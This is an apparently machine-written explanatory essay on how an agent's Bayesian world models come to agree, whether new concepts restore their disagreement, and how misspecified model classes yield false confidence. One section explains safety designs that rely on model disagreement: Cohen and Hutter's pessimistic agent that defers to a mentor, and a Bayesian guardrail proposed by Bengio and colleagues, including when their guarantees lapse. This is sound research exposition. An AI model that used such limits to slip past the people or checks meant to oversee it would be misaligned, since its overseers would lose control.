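# Does ontological change restore disagreement among an agent's world models?

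## How world models come to agree, and why an agent's caution depends on it

A world model is a hypothesis about how an environment behaves. Given any history of events and the agent's next action, it assigns a probability to each thing the agent could observe. An agent that doesn't know which world model is correct can keep several and shift its confidence towards the ones that predict well. Bayesian probability theory is the standard account of how to do this. As the agent gathers evidence, the models it still has confidence in usually come to agree. Some theorists have designed agents that act cautiously or ask a human to decide while their models disagree, and act on their own once the models agree.

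All of this happens within a list of models drawn up beforehand, but inquirers sometimes change the list. A chemist in 1760 could not give even a small probability to the theory that burning consumes oxygen, because nobody yet had the concept of oxygen. Ontological change is a change in the concepts or hypotheses that an agent can represent, rather than in the probabilities it gives to those it already has. Whether it restores disagreement that evidence had removed, and the agent's caution along with it, depends first on how the disagreement goes away.

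### Weighing two models

Suppose an agent has a machine with a button and a lamp that shows green or red after each press. Model A gives green a probability of 0.9, and model B gives it 0.6. Before the first press, the agent gives each model a weight of one half. These starting weights are its prior. After the press, each model's likelihood is the probability it gave to the color that appears. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior weight by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1. The new weights are the posterior.

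After one green, the products are 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. Each further green multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, and each red divides them by four, because B gives red four times the probability that A does. After ten greens in a row, the odds on A are about 58 to 1. The hypothesis class is the set of models to which the agent gives nonzero probability, here A and B.

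### Model uncertainty and predictive disagreement

Model uncertainty and predictive disagreement can both shrink as the agent learns. Model uncertainty is how widely the posterior spreads over different models. Predictive disagreement is how much the predictions of the models that still carry weight differ on a given future question. From here on, "collapse" means predictive disagreement shrinking towards zero.

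Suppose the machine also has a lever that the agent has never pulled, and the agent has two different models, C and D, which both give green a probability of 0.9 on every press. Under C the lever does nothing, and under D it sets the machine on fire. However many times the agent presses the button, its weights on C and D won't change. Its model uncertainty therefore stays the same, even though the models agree about the button and disagree only about the lever. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, set aside the goal of identifying the correct hypothesis because a learner cannot tell apart hypotheses that give the same predictive probabilities from some point on. The difference between model uncertainty and disagreement about predictions also matters in practice. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticises a common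 method of choosing training data because it reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters, which may have little to do with the predictions anyone needs.

Whether disagreement can remain after model uncertainty has almost gone depends on whether the measure of disagreement weights the models. Suppose two models have weights of 0.999 and 0.001, and one gives a disaster a probability of 0 while the other gives it a probability of 1. An agent that takes a weighted average of its models finds almost no disagreement, but an agent that considers every model with a weight above 0.0001 finds as much as it would if the weights were equal.

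### Two measures

Both of the usual measures do count by weight. For the variance between models, let a model with weight w put the probability of some outcome at p, and let a model with weight 1 − w put it at q. The average prediction is m = wp + (1 − w)q. The first model lies at a distance of (1 − w)(p − q) from m, and the second lies w(p − q) away on the other side. The weighted mean of the squared distances comes to

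w(1 − w)(p − q)².

For A and B at equal weights, this is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225. The agent's total variance for the next press, m(1 − m), is 0.1875. The remaining 0.165 comes from chance within each model, and learning which model is right would not remove it.

The second measure, mutual information, makes the same division using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For A and B that is 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the difference can be large only if the averaged prediction is uncertain while each separate prediction is fairly certain, which requires the models to contradict one another. Mutual information is also how much the agent expects its model uncertainty to fall once it sees the outcome. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via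 Disagreement"* (2022) traces the quantity to work by Lindley in 1956. Machine-learning researchers call it BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

The agent's uncertainty about which model is right limits both measures. The variance cannot exceed w(1 − w), and the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the weights. Both are computed only from the models on the list and their weights, so a possibility missing from the list adds nothing to either. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) accordingly treats the mutual information as an estimate, based on the agent's present beliefs, of how much there really is to learn.

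### How evidence moves disagreement

For the lamp, the figures run as follows.

| Evidence so far | Weight on A | Model uncertainty (bits) | Variance between models | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.0225 | 0.091 |
| Ten greens | 0.983 | 0.12 | 0.0015 | 0.007 |
| Ten greens, then a red | 0.935 | 0.35 | 0.0055 | 0.026 |

The agent could not have expected the rise in the last row. Before the first press, it expects green with probability 0.75, which would take the weight on A to 0.6, and red with probability 0.25, which would take it to 0.2. The average of these is 0.5, the weight A already has. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that this holds generally. By the agent's own probabilities, the expected next weight of any model equals its current weight, which makes the weight a martingale. Since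 entropy and w(1 − w) are both concave, spreading a weight around its average cannot raise their expected value. The agent therefore never expects its model uncertainty within a fixed class to rise, although a surprising observation, such as a red after ten greens, can still raise it.

Predictive disagreement about a particular question has no such protection. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, gives an example. Two opinions assign an event G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and both treat a coin toss as fair and independent of G. Both therefore assign a probability of 0.5 to a "match", meaning heads with G or tails without it. If the coin lands heads, a match occurs exactly when G does, so the two probabilities of a match become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose these opinions are two equally weighted models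 inside one agent. The toss carries no information about which model is right, so their weights stay equal. Yet the variance between their probabilities of a match rises from 0 to 0.16 however the coin lands, and the agent could have foreseen this.

QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a similar example about forecasts as a whole. Two agents' forecasts start at a distance of 0.200. After one observation, the expected distance rises to 0.233 under one agent's probabilities and to 0.300 under the other's. A second observation reduces it to zero. Renewed disagreement therefore doesn't prove that an agent's concepts have changed, since ordinary evidence can also produce it.

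### The merging theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two probability functions over all infinite sequences of observations, P and Q, come to agree about the future if every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P (in the technical phrase, Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P). With Q-probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event, each conditional on the data so far, goes to zero as the data accumulate.

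QuantEcon's proof of why the forecasts of P and Q come to agree uses the ratio of the probability Q assigned to the data so far to the probability P assigned to it. Under P, this ratio is a martingale and converges to a finite limit. Under Q, the limit is also above zero. The distance between the two forecasts equals the expected size of the ratio's remaining change under P, divided by twice the ratio's current value, so the forecasts coincide when no further change is expected.

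For a single agent, let Q be the true world model and P the agent's averaged forecast. If the true model is in the class with a prior weight of, say, 0.01, then P gives every event at least a hundredth of its true probability, so the condition holds. Sterkenburg and de Heide, following the economists Kalai and Lehrer, call this holding a grain of the truth. The assumption that the true model is in the class is called realizability, and machine-learning work often adopts it in passing. For example, *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) assumes that the model contains the true parameters before describing convergence to them.

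Merging concerns only predictions, so models like C and D can still share the weight for ever. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a stronger assumption, that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They show that if no two models in a countable class are the same distribution, the posterior probability of the true model then converges to 1. The logarithm of the odds in its favour grows at a steady average rate. If A is the true model of the lamp, its odds grow by a factor of about 1.25 per press and typically reach 99 to 1 after about twenty presses.

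The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the rate depends heavily on what is being forecast. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist who initially put the chance of heads at about 0.11 and 0.89. The lecture draws 80 coins from the sceptic's prior and flips each one 2,000 times. The average distance between the two agents' forecasts of the entire future is still 0.489 after 500 flips and 0.299 after 2,000. Their forecasts of the next flip differ by less than 0.004 after 2,000 flips. An agent's world models can therefore nearly agree about the next observation while still disagreeing substantially about the long-run future.

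### An agent that is cautious while its models disagree

Cohen and Hutter build an agent on these facts. It is a reinforcement learner, so it tries to collect reward over time, and it is idealised, because running it on a rich class of models would take too much computation. The agent holds a countable class of world models, and Cohen and Hutter assume that one of them is true. It also has a mentor, which may be a human or a policy that the designers already trust, and at any step it can let the mentor choose the action.

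The designers pick a number β between 0 and 1. At each step the agent ranks its models by posterior weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. For each policy, it calculates the expected discounted reward under every model in this set and keeps the lowest value. It then prefers the policy whose lowest value is highest. With β at 0.95, the agent in the lamp example would consult both models at the start but only A after ten greens, since A alone then has a weight of 0.983. The red that follows lowers A's weight to 0.935, so B returns to the set.

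Whether the agent defers to its mentor is a separate calculation:

1. It draws one world model at random from its posterior, and one model of the mentor's behaviour from a second posterior that it keeps for the purpose.
2. It computes the reward it would expect if the mentor acted that way in that world.
3. It compares this with its own best worst-case value plus a positive random amount. If the mentor's figure is higher, the mentor acts.
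4. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's best worst-case value is zero, which means that every policy looks worthless under some model in the top set.

The rule leads the agent to query the mentor only when its models disagree about reward. If the top set contains a single model and the random draw lands on it, the agent's worst-case value is the best that any policy can achieve in that model. The mentor cannot do better, so the agent does not query. For the mentor to look better, the drawn model has to predict more reward than the most pessimistic model in the top set.

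Cohen and Hutter's Merging of Top Opinions lemma describes what happens over time. For any β below 1, with probability 1, the greatest distance between the truth and any model in the top set goes to zero. Each model either merges with the truth or loses its posterior weight, and none of the total weight is lost in the limit, so the top set eventually contains only models that have merged. As a result, the agent's expected reward comes to at least match the mentor's, and the probability of querying the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either.

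There is a restriction in the lemma's application to the agent: the top models come to agree about what will happen under the policy that the agent actually follows. About actions it never takes they may differ for good, and the safety theorem relies on this. Take any event E that has never occurred and that is computationally simple enough for models in the class to detect. Alongside the true model μ, the class contains a twin that matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward ever after. As long as E has not happened the two have predicted identically, so their weights keep the ratio c that they had in the prior, just as C and D did. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the top set, every route to E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent will not take one. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own initiative is at least

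1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the truth. With w(μ) at 0.01 and c at 0.1, a guarantee of 99 per cent needs a β of 0.99999. So the agent's reluctance to do unprecedented things survives on disagreement that no observation can touch, while its habit of asking for help lives on disagreement that evidence wears away.

A later design with a simpler rule gives an idea of how quickly an agent can stop asking for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates a demonstrator and whose models predict the demonstrator's behaviour. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its top models gives it, and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If two top models give "left" 0.9 and 0.6 and "right" 0.1 and 0.4, the minimums sum to 0.7, so the agent defers with probability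 0.3, which is the difference between the models' probabilities for either action. Once both models are in the top set, their weights don't affect this result. In a toy problem with about half a million candidate models, the imitator made 487 queries on average over 32,768 steps, or about 1.5 per cent of steps, and none of the simulated clients quit in dissatisfaction. The guarantee again assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is in the model class.

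Bengio and colleagues apply this approach to a guardrail that blocks risky actions. They search for a theory that is plausible given the evidence and pessimistic about harm, and use its estimate as an upper bound on the true risk. Their bounds require the prior to give the true theory non-zero weight.

In all of these designs, the class of models is fixed before the first observation. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so a model that starts with zero weight stays at zero, and Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that a standard Bayesian has no way to admit a hypothesis that someone formulates later. The agent stops asking for help because the models in the original class have come to agree. If it then acquires a new concept, and with it models it could not have stated before, do its models start to disagree again?

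## Kinds of ontological change and the conditions for renewed disagreement

A new concept can restore disagreement only through its effect on the agent's models, which can take several forms. Translation, such as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, only restates the models in a new vocabulary, so every old statement has exactly one counterpart. Refinement splits old possibilities into finer ones, as when a doctor learns that a disease comes in two variants. Expansion adds possibilities that the old list left out. Merging occurs when the agent finds that two things it had counted separately are one. A surprising event that the old concepts can already describe, such as a red lamp after ten green ones, can also revive disagreement, even though it changes no concepts.

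Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone comes to consider new possibilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides this process into two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities, then extends its beliefs to cover them. Disagreement depends on both stages, because the agent's models must differ and the agent must weight them so that the difference matters.

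### Refinement and expansion at the cinema

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. She doesn't know what is on tonight, but she considers two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy, which makes four possibilities. Then she remembers that her French and German are poor, so her enjoyment will also depend on whether the language is difficult. Each of the four possibilities splits in two, making eight. This is refinement. If she had instead realised that the film might be a drama, she would have added a French drama and a German drama to the original four, making six. This is expansion, because thriller and comedy turned out not to cover all the genres.

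The number of possibilities doesn't distinguish refinement from expansion. If only French films varied in difficulty, the refinement would also produce six. Steele and Stefánsson therefore measure the length of a possibility by how many basic propositions are true in it. "French and thriller" has length two, and "French and thriller and difficult" has length three. A pure refinement and a pure expansion both add possibilities, but only the refinement makes any of them longer. A single discovery can also mix the two.

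On Steele and Stefánsson's account, either kind of growth replaces the whole possibility space. They define a possibility as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every basic proposition the agent is aware of. A new proposition changes what each assignment has to cover, so strictly speaking no old possibility survives, even if its description stays the same. "Thriller" now corresponds to a different set of possibilities and may bear differently on other propositions. If the filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and associates easy language with thrillers, the thought of difficulty will make her expect a thriller more than she did before. This is one of several counterexamples to Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that new awareness leaves the probability ratios of old possibilities unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no clear boundary separates the beliefs a new concept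 affects from those it leaves alone.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all awareness growth is refinement. In her example, someone holding a wrapped book thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and only later thinks of short stories. De Canson says this person already had the proposition "something else", which now splits into "short stories" and "something else still". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of such a catch-all, because the agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including ones it cannot articulate. De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a catch-all without being able to list its contents. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, "something else" may well be the most likely answer.

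Whether a change counts as refinement or expansion can depend on how the agent's original possibilities are described. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes a guest in a flat that a tenant, Bob, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and assumes it is Bob or the landlord, then realizes there might be a second tenant. This refines "tenant" if her original possibilities were "landlord" and "tenant", but expands the list if they were "landlord" and "Bob". Since the same change fits both labels, the label alone cannot determine whether disagreement returns.

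### Two conditions

Disagreement between two models depends on the variance between them, w(1 − w)(p − q)², where p and q are their predictions and w and 1 − w are their weights. A change restores disagreement only if a new or revived model still has appreciable weight after the agent has taken the old evidence into account. That model must also differ from the incumbent, the model that the evidence had favoured, on a question the agent has yet to face.

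These requirements are hard to meet together, because a model that disagrees with the incumbent about the future usually disagreed with it about the past too. Suppose the filmgoer has a record of thirty evenings, all thrillers or comedies, when she first thinks of dramas. A model on which one film in three is a drama gives this record a probability of about five in a million, so it gets almost no weight. A model on which one film in a hundred is a drama gives it a probability of 0.74 and remains plausible, but it hardly differs from the old model about tomorrow. On a third model, the cinema always shows dramas on public holidays and never on other days. If none of the thirty evenings was a holiday, this model fits the record as well as the old one does, and the two disagree completely about the next holiday. Renewed disagreement therefore tends to concern circumstances that the old evidence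 didn't cover.

A model that fits the past perfectly may still start with little weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of someone who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next number is probably 4, but it could be 5 if the street continues with the prime numbers. The observed numbers don't favour either rule, but the disagreement stays small because the walker finds the prime rule much less plausible to begin with.

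A new hypothesis can also fit the data so well that it changes the learner's mind but leaves little disagreement. In another example from the *Treatise*, a learner regards every proportion of black ravens between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Any exact proportion then has a prior probability of zero, so no number of black ravens can confirm that all ravens are black. One remedy is to give that hypothesis half of the prior. After n black ravens and no others, its weight is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three ravens, this weight is 0.8. The probability that the next thousand ravens will all be black is 1 under the new hypothesis and 0.004 under the original spread of proportions, and the variance between their predictions is 0.16. After a hundred ravens, these probabilities are still far apart, at 1 and 0.09, but the variance has fallen to 0.008 because the new hypothesis has a weight of 0.99.

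Discoveries can reduce uncertainty as well. In a model by the economist Quitze Valenzuela-Stookey, discovering a new consequence of one's actions can rule out states that had seemed possible. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes an agent that isn't sure whether it is unaware of anything, but believes that if it is, a certain claim is true. When the agent becomes aware of something new, it learns that it had not been fully aware, and so becomes certain of the claim.

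### Translation, and what happens when priors are reset

If an agent converts its temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit and keeps each model's weight, the models make the same predictions as before, so the conversion cannot bring about either condition for renewed disagreement. The agent might instead choose its priors again in the new vocabulary, for instance by the principle of indifference, which spreads probability evenly over the possibilities.

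With a finite list this makes no difference, because equal weights stay equal under any renaming, as *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out. The lamp's models A and B would go back to one half each, and the ten recorded greens would then return them to their later weights. Switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit also makes no difference for a continuous range, because equal intervals on one scale are equal on the other. A non-linear change of scale can change the probabilities. If an unknown chance of success is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it has a probability of one quarter of being below one quarter. If the agent instead spreads its belief evenly over the square root of the chance, that probability becomes one half.

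Reapplying the old evidence removes most of this effect. After 90 successes in 100 trials, the two priors give forecasts of 0.8922 and 0.8916 for the next trial. An agent that reset its current weights and discarded its records would recover all of its early disagreement, but only by forgetting, which would work just as well without a new vocabulary.

Resetting matters more if the new vocabulary divides a category. An agent that has recorded ravens as black or not black might switch to black, white or coloured. If it is indifferent over three proportions instead of two, its initial probability of a black raven falls from one half to one third. After a hundred black ravens, the probability that the next one is not black is 2/103 instead of 1/102, which is almost double. This could matter if the rare outcome were a disaster.

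*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* favours a prior that gives each model a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple translations, and even simple regroupings, then change the weights by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large. If a new programming language shortened the description of model B by ten bits relative to A, B's prior odds would rise 1,024-fold. If A were true, the lamp's agent would need about 31 presses to offset this.

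### Merging two concepts, and meeting a surprise

Merging usually removes disagreement. De Canson mentions someone who wonders whether a book is by bell hooks or by Gloria Jean Watkins, without knowing that they are the same person. Once this person finds out, the two possibilities become one, with a probability equal to the sum of the original two.

But merging also pools evidence, and the pooled evidence may conflict. Suppose an agent believes that it has been using two lamp machines, one in the mornings and one in the evenings, and starts with equal weights on models A and B for each. The morning machine has shown ten greens, which puts the odds on A at 58 to 1. The evening machine has shown seven greens and five reds, which puts the odds on B at 60 to 1, so the agent is nearly sure about both machines. Then it discovers that there is only one machine. Given the combined record of seventeen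 greens and five reds, A's weight is 0.49, and the variance between the models is back at 0.0225, where it stood before the first press. Disagreement returns without a new model because the existing models must now explain both sets of data.

A surprise that the old vocabulary can describe, like the red lamp after ten greens, also restores disagreement by revival, because model B had kept some weight. The agent knew in advance what each model implied about a red lamp.

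An agent's updated probabilities are less determinate when it could not have described the evidence beforehand. Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, considers a patient who gives disease A a probability of one half and diseases B and C a quarter each. His doctor tells him that C has two variants and that his tests exclude the second. Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, the patient first extends his old probabilities to the finer possibilities and then updates in the usual way. If he splits C's quarter equally between its two variants, his new probabilities for A, B and C are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. But the rule doesn't require an equal split, so the probability of A could be anywhere from one half to two thirds.

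The doctor's news left A and B unchanged, but some unforeseen evidence neither implies nor excludes any of the old possibilities. Piermont shows that the rule then requires only that possibilities with zero probability stay at zero, so one with even a small positive probability can become likely again. After ten greens from the lamp, an agent that judged such evidence to be 58 times as likely under B as under A would return to even odds between them.

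### A refinement that old evidence cannot settle

Suppose an agent has seen a procedure succeed in about 90 per cent of trials, and its one remaining model gives every trial an independent 0.9 chance of success. It then learns to recognise an attribute present at random in half of all trials. Two finer models complete the coarse one.

| Model | Success overall | Success with the attribute | Success without it |
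|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse model | 90% | Not expressible | Not expressible |
| First completion | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| Second completion | 90% | 81% | 99% |

Both completions give any sequence of successes and failures the same probability as the coarse model did, so they agree on every question the agent could ask before. The old record, however long, therefore cannot change the odds between them, and they keep whatever weights the agent gives them on learning of the attribute. If these weights are equal, the variance between their predictions for a trial with the attribute is 0.25 × 0.18² = 0.0081, and the mutual information is 0.078 bits, not far below the 0.091 bits at the start of the lamp example. The averaged forecast for such a trial is still 90 per cent, so an agent that looked only at its average would not detect the disagreement.

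Old evidence cannot determine which completion is correct, but it limits how much they can differ. If an attribute is present in half the trials and the overall success rate is 90 per cent, the success rate among trials with the attribute must lie between 80 and 100 per cent. A rarer attribute allows a wider range. If it is present in one trial in ten, those trials might include all the failures or none, so their success rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

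Refinement doesn't guarantee disagreement, because the new attribute may be irrelevant. If the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a completion with 90 per cent success in both cases, and 0.05 to each of the other two, the variance is 0.0008, a tenth of what it was. The old record doesn't determine which set of weights to use, although an agent that keeps several priors at once could leave the choice open.

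The disagreement lasts until the agent records the attribute together with the outcome, and then it can end quickly. One failure with the attribute present favours the second completion by 19 to 1. If the first completion is true, its odds grow by a factor of about 1.33 per trial and typically reach 99 to 1 after about sixteen trials. If the agent has video of the old trials and the attribute is visible in it, the agent could review the footage instead of waiting for new trials, and a hundred trials would almost certainly settle the disagreement.

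### Created, or only inexpressible before?

Before the agent learned of the new attribute, it had one model, so any measure of disagreement computed from its models and their weights was zero. But neither the attribute nor the agent's old beliefs determined the new weights. When an event turns out to consist of two finer events, Piermont's rule fixes the sum of their probabilities but not how the agent should divide it. Two agents with identical beliefs could therefore learn of the same attribute and arrive at variances of 0.0081 and zero.

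Halpern and Piermont give a formal version of this. Their agents can have "shadow propositions", vague stand-ins for whatever they are unaware of. In one example, an agent has two, one true and one false. When it becomes aware of a real proposition, it doesn't know which stand-in this was, and it assigns probability α to the true one and 1 − α to the false one. Halpern and Piermont note that the original model doesn't contain this uncertainty, since the agent couldn't reason about a proposition it was unaware of.

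De Canson's view suggests that the disagreement was there all along, but the agent had no way to express it. She treats awareness growth as an increase in discernment, in which the agent keeps the old propositions and learns to distinguish cases it used to lump together. A success rate of 90 per cent was always compatible with both completions, and the agent never had any reason to prefer one.

Mahtani goes further, arguing that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. News of a second tenant will surprise the guest in the flat only mildly if it is her first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, but it will astonish her if she is a close friend who has often stayed there. The possibility hadn't occurred to her in either case, so Mahtani explains the difference by an attitude the guest already had, which would also have shown in the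 bets she was willing to accept. On this account, even the weights may have existed beforehand as dispositions. Mahtani doesn't extend the argument to radically new concepts, where it works less well, since the chemist of 1760 can hardly have had a disposition to bet on oxygen.

The case that ontological change creates disagreement is stronger for an agent that consists of an explicit list of models and weights, because it has nowhere to store such a disposition. The weights on the two completions are new, and so is the disagreement measured from them, but the gap in the agent's evidence existed before the change. Trials recorded without the attribute gave no evidence about which completion was right. An agent that treated its lack of disagreement as knowledge would have been just as confident in a rate of 90 per cent in the half of cases where the true rate was 81 per cent.

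## Confidence when the true hypothesis is missing

The coarse model of the procedure was at least right about the overall success rate, but an agent can have no correct model at all. Statisticians then call its class of models misspecified. Bayes' rule still divides all of the agent's confidence among the models it has, and those models can come to agree as closely as they would if one of them were true.

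### The nearest wrong model

The evidence favours the model nearest the truth in relative entropy, which statisticians also call Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an outcome x has a true probability of g(x) and a model gives it f(x), the relative entropy is the sum over all outcomes of

g(x) log₂ [g(x) / f(x)].

A model's relative entropy is the average number of bits per observation by which the log probability under the true distribution exceeds the log probability under the model. It is zero only if the model's probabilities are the true ones. Each observation shifts the log odds between two models, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies. The model closer to the truth therefore gains steadily on the other, even if it is itself far from the truth.

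Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's two models put the chance of heads at 0.6 and 0.7. Their relative entropies are 0.029 and 0.126 bits. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds on 0.6 are about 790 to 1, and the models' disagreement about the next toss, measured as variance, has dropped to about 0.00001. The agent now confidently expects heads 60 per cent of the time.

Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses. That set has one member if the class contains the truth, but otherwise it may have several, and the posterior may keep shifting among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the theory in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) to very large classes, such as all smooth curves that might fit some data.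 They proved that the posterior gathers around the point of least relative entropy if the prior puts enough weight near that point and the class isn't too complex.

A class of models that omits the true hypothesis can still give the right answer to some questions. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider an analyst who fits a curve assuming that the errors are normally distributed. Under their conditions, the analyst recovers the true curve even if the errors follow some other distribution. But the analyst can't tell from the models' agreement which of their shared conclusions are sound.

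### Equally wrong models

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows that an agent usually becomes confident in one of two models even when both are equally far from the truth and neither has a steady advantage. The simplest case is a fair coin with two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6 and start with equal weights. Every head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.6 model by 1.5 and every tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails.

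A fair coin tossed 100 times has about a 48 per cent chance of producing a difference of at least eight between heads and tails, which is enough to give one model more than 95 per cent of the posterior. Longer records make the problem worse, because the difference typically grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Yang and Zhu calculate that the chance of both models keeping more than 1 per cent of the posterior is 27 per cent after a thousand tosses and 0.9 per cent after a million. With a large data set, the agent is almost certain to be nearly sure of one model, even though the data contain no evidence for either over the other.

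The same difference determines the agent's confidence within a single long run. It follows a random walk, which keeps returning to zero, but the average wait between returns is infinite. The agent may be nearly sure of 0.6 for a very long time, then go through a period of disagreement and become nearly sure of 0.4, although neither the coin nor the agent's concepts have changed. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities can be badly calibrated, and conclusions about causes can be mistaken.

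Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble. If the two models are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is nearer the truth, so the posterior must eventually favour it. But after a thousand tosses, the worse model has more than 99 per cent of the posterior in 14.8 per cent of data sets. Yang and Zhu say the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". The method works better when both models err in the same direction, as 0.4 and 0.42 do, because the nearer one then dominates.

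Evolutionary trees show how species descend from common ancestors. Bayesian analyses of DNA often give one tree a probability of nearly 100 per cent, then give a conflicting tree the same support when biologists change the selection of species. Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why. All such analyses rely on simplified models of how DNA changes, so every candidate tree is assessed with a false model. In one simulation, the model with the true tree was only slightly less wrong than its rivals. With sequences of 10,000 sites, the analysis gave the true tree a posterior probability below 1 per cent in a quarter of the data sets.

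Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in economics and neuroscience. A well-known study had compared nine versions of a model of the economy and given one of them a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the study's data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison each time. In 35 per cent of the resamples, one version received a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same version. Five different versions did so across the resamples.

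For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues derived what makes the result vary so much from one data set to the next. It varies more if the models approximate the truth in very different ways, if each has flexibility that the other lacks, or if they understate the variability of the data. They find that a set of a few very different models is especially prone to false certainty, which is a problem for a designer who chooses such a set so that disagreement will be easy to see and can serve as a warning. They consider it safer to fill the space between the extremes with many models, preferably a continuous range.

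### Adding the missing model

Suppose the agent, whose two models put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, sees 54 heads in 100 tosses and then adds a model in which the coin is fair. It gives the new model the same prior weight as each of the others and scores all three on those 100 tosses.

| Class | Weight on 0.4 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 0.6 | Model uncertainty (bits) | Variance between models | Forecast of heads |
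|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 4% | – | 96% | 0.23 | 0.00145 | 0.592 |
| Three models | 2% | 59% | 39% | 1.07 | 0.00265 | 0.538 |

Model uncertainty rises again, to 1.07 bits, which is more than the 1 bit the agent had before the first toss. The variance between predictions nearly doubles but is still only about a quarter of its initial value of 0.01. It stays low because the new model lies between the old ones, and much of the weight that the 0.6 model loses goes to the new one, whose prediction differs by only 0.1.

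The variance between models is larger for a question about the more distant future. The chance of at least 55 heads in the next 100 tosses is about 0.18 for a fair coin, 0.87 under the 0.6 model and almost zero under the 0.4 model. For this question, the variance rises from about 0.03 to 0.11. An agent that monitored only its forecasts of the next toss would miss most of the change.

The original variance also understated the agent's error. A variance of 0.00145 means the forecasts typically differed from their average by about 0.038, but that average was off by 0.092. The new model reduces the agent's error to 0.038 while increasing the disagreement among its models.

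If the coin is fair, the renewed disagreement is temporary. The odds favouring 0.5 over 0.6 grow by about 2 per cent per toss and typically reach 99 to 1 after about 200 more tosses. These figures assume an equal prior for the new model, which the example does not justify. Yang and Zhu discuss the same remedy for evolutionary trees, where a tree on which several species split off at the same moment corresponds to the fair coin. Including this tree removes the false certainty in their simplest case, but biologists may find it implausible, and the result depends heavily on the tree's prior.

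### Detecting that a model is missing

Neither measure of disagreement can reveal that the fair coin is missing, since both use only the models on the list. The total probability that the class gave to the evidence would have shown how badly the whole class was doing, but Bayes' rule discards this information when it divides by that total to make the weights sum to 1.

Suppose the two-model agent has now seen 208 heads in 400 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin. It puts 99.8 per cent of its weight on the 0.6 model, so hardly any disagreement is left. But this record is 137 times as probable under a fair coin as under the 0.6 model.

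A predictive check can reveal the problem. The agent uses its favoured model to calculate or simulate the data it should see, then compares this with what happened. Under the 0.6 model, 400 tosses should produce about 240 heads, and the chance of 208 or fewer is less than one in a thousand. The 0.4 model fits even worse. The agent can therefore reject both models without having a third. Similarly, Yang and Zhu expect a classical test by the statistician David Cox to reject every model in problems like theirs, but they add that biologists seldom use it because there are so many possible trees and the calculations are demanding.

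The other approach is to compare the class with a baseline model that makes few assumptions and can adapt to many patterns. For the coin, the baseline could start by treating every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It gives the record of 400 tosses about 24 times the probability that the two-model class gives it. The agent can infer from this that its class is missing something, and the baseline's estimate suggests that the missing hypothesis is a chance of heads near 0.52.

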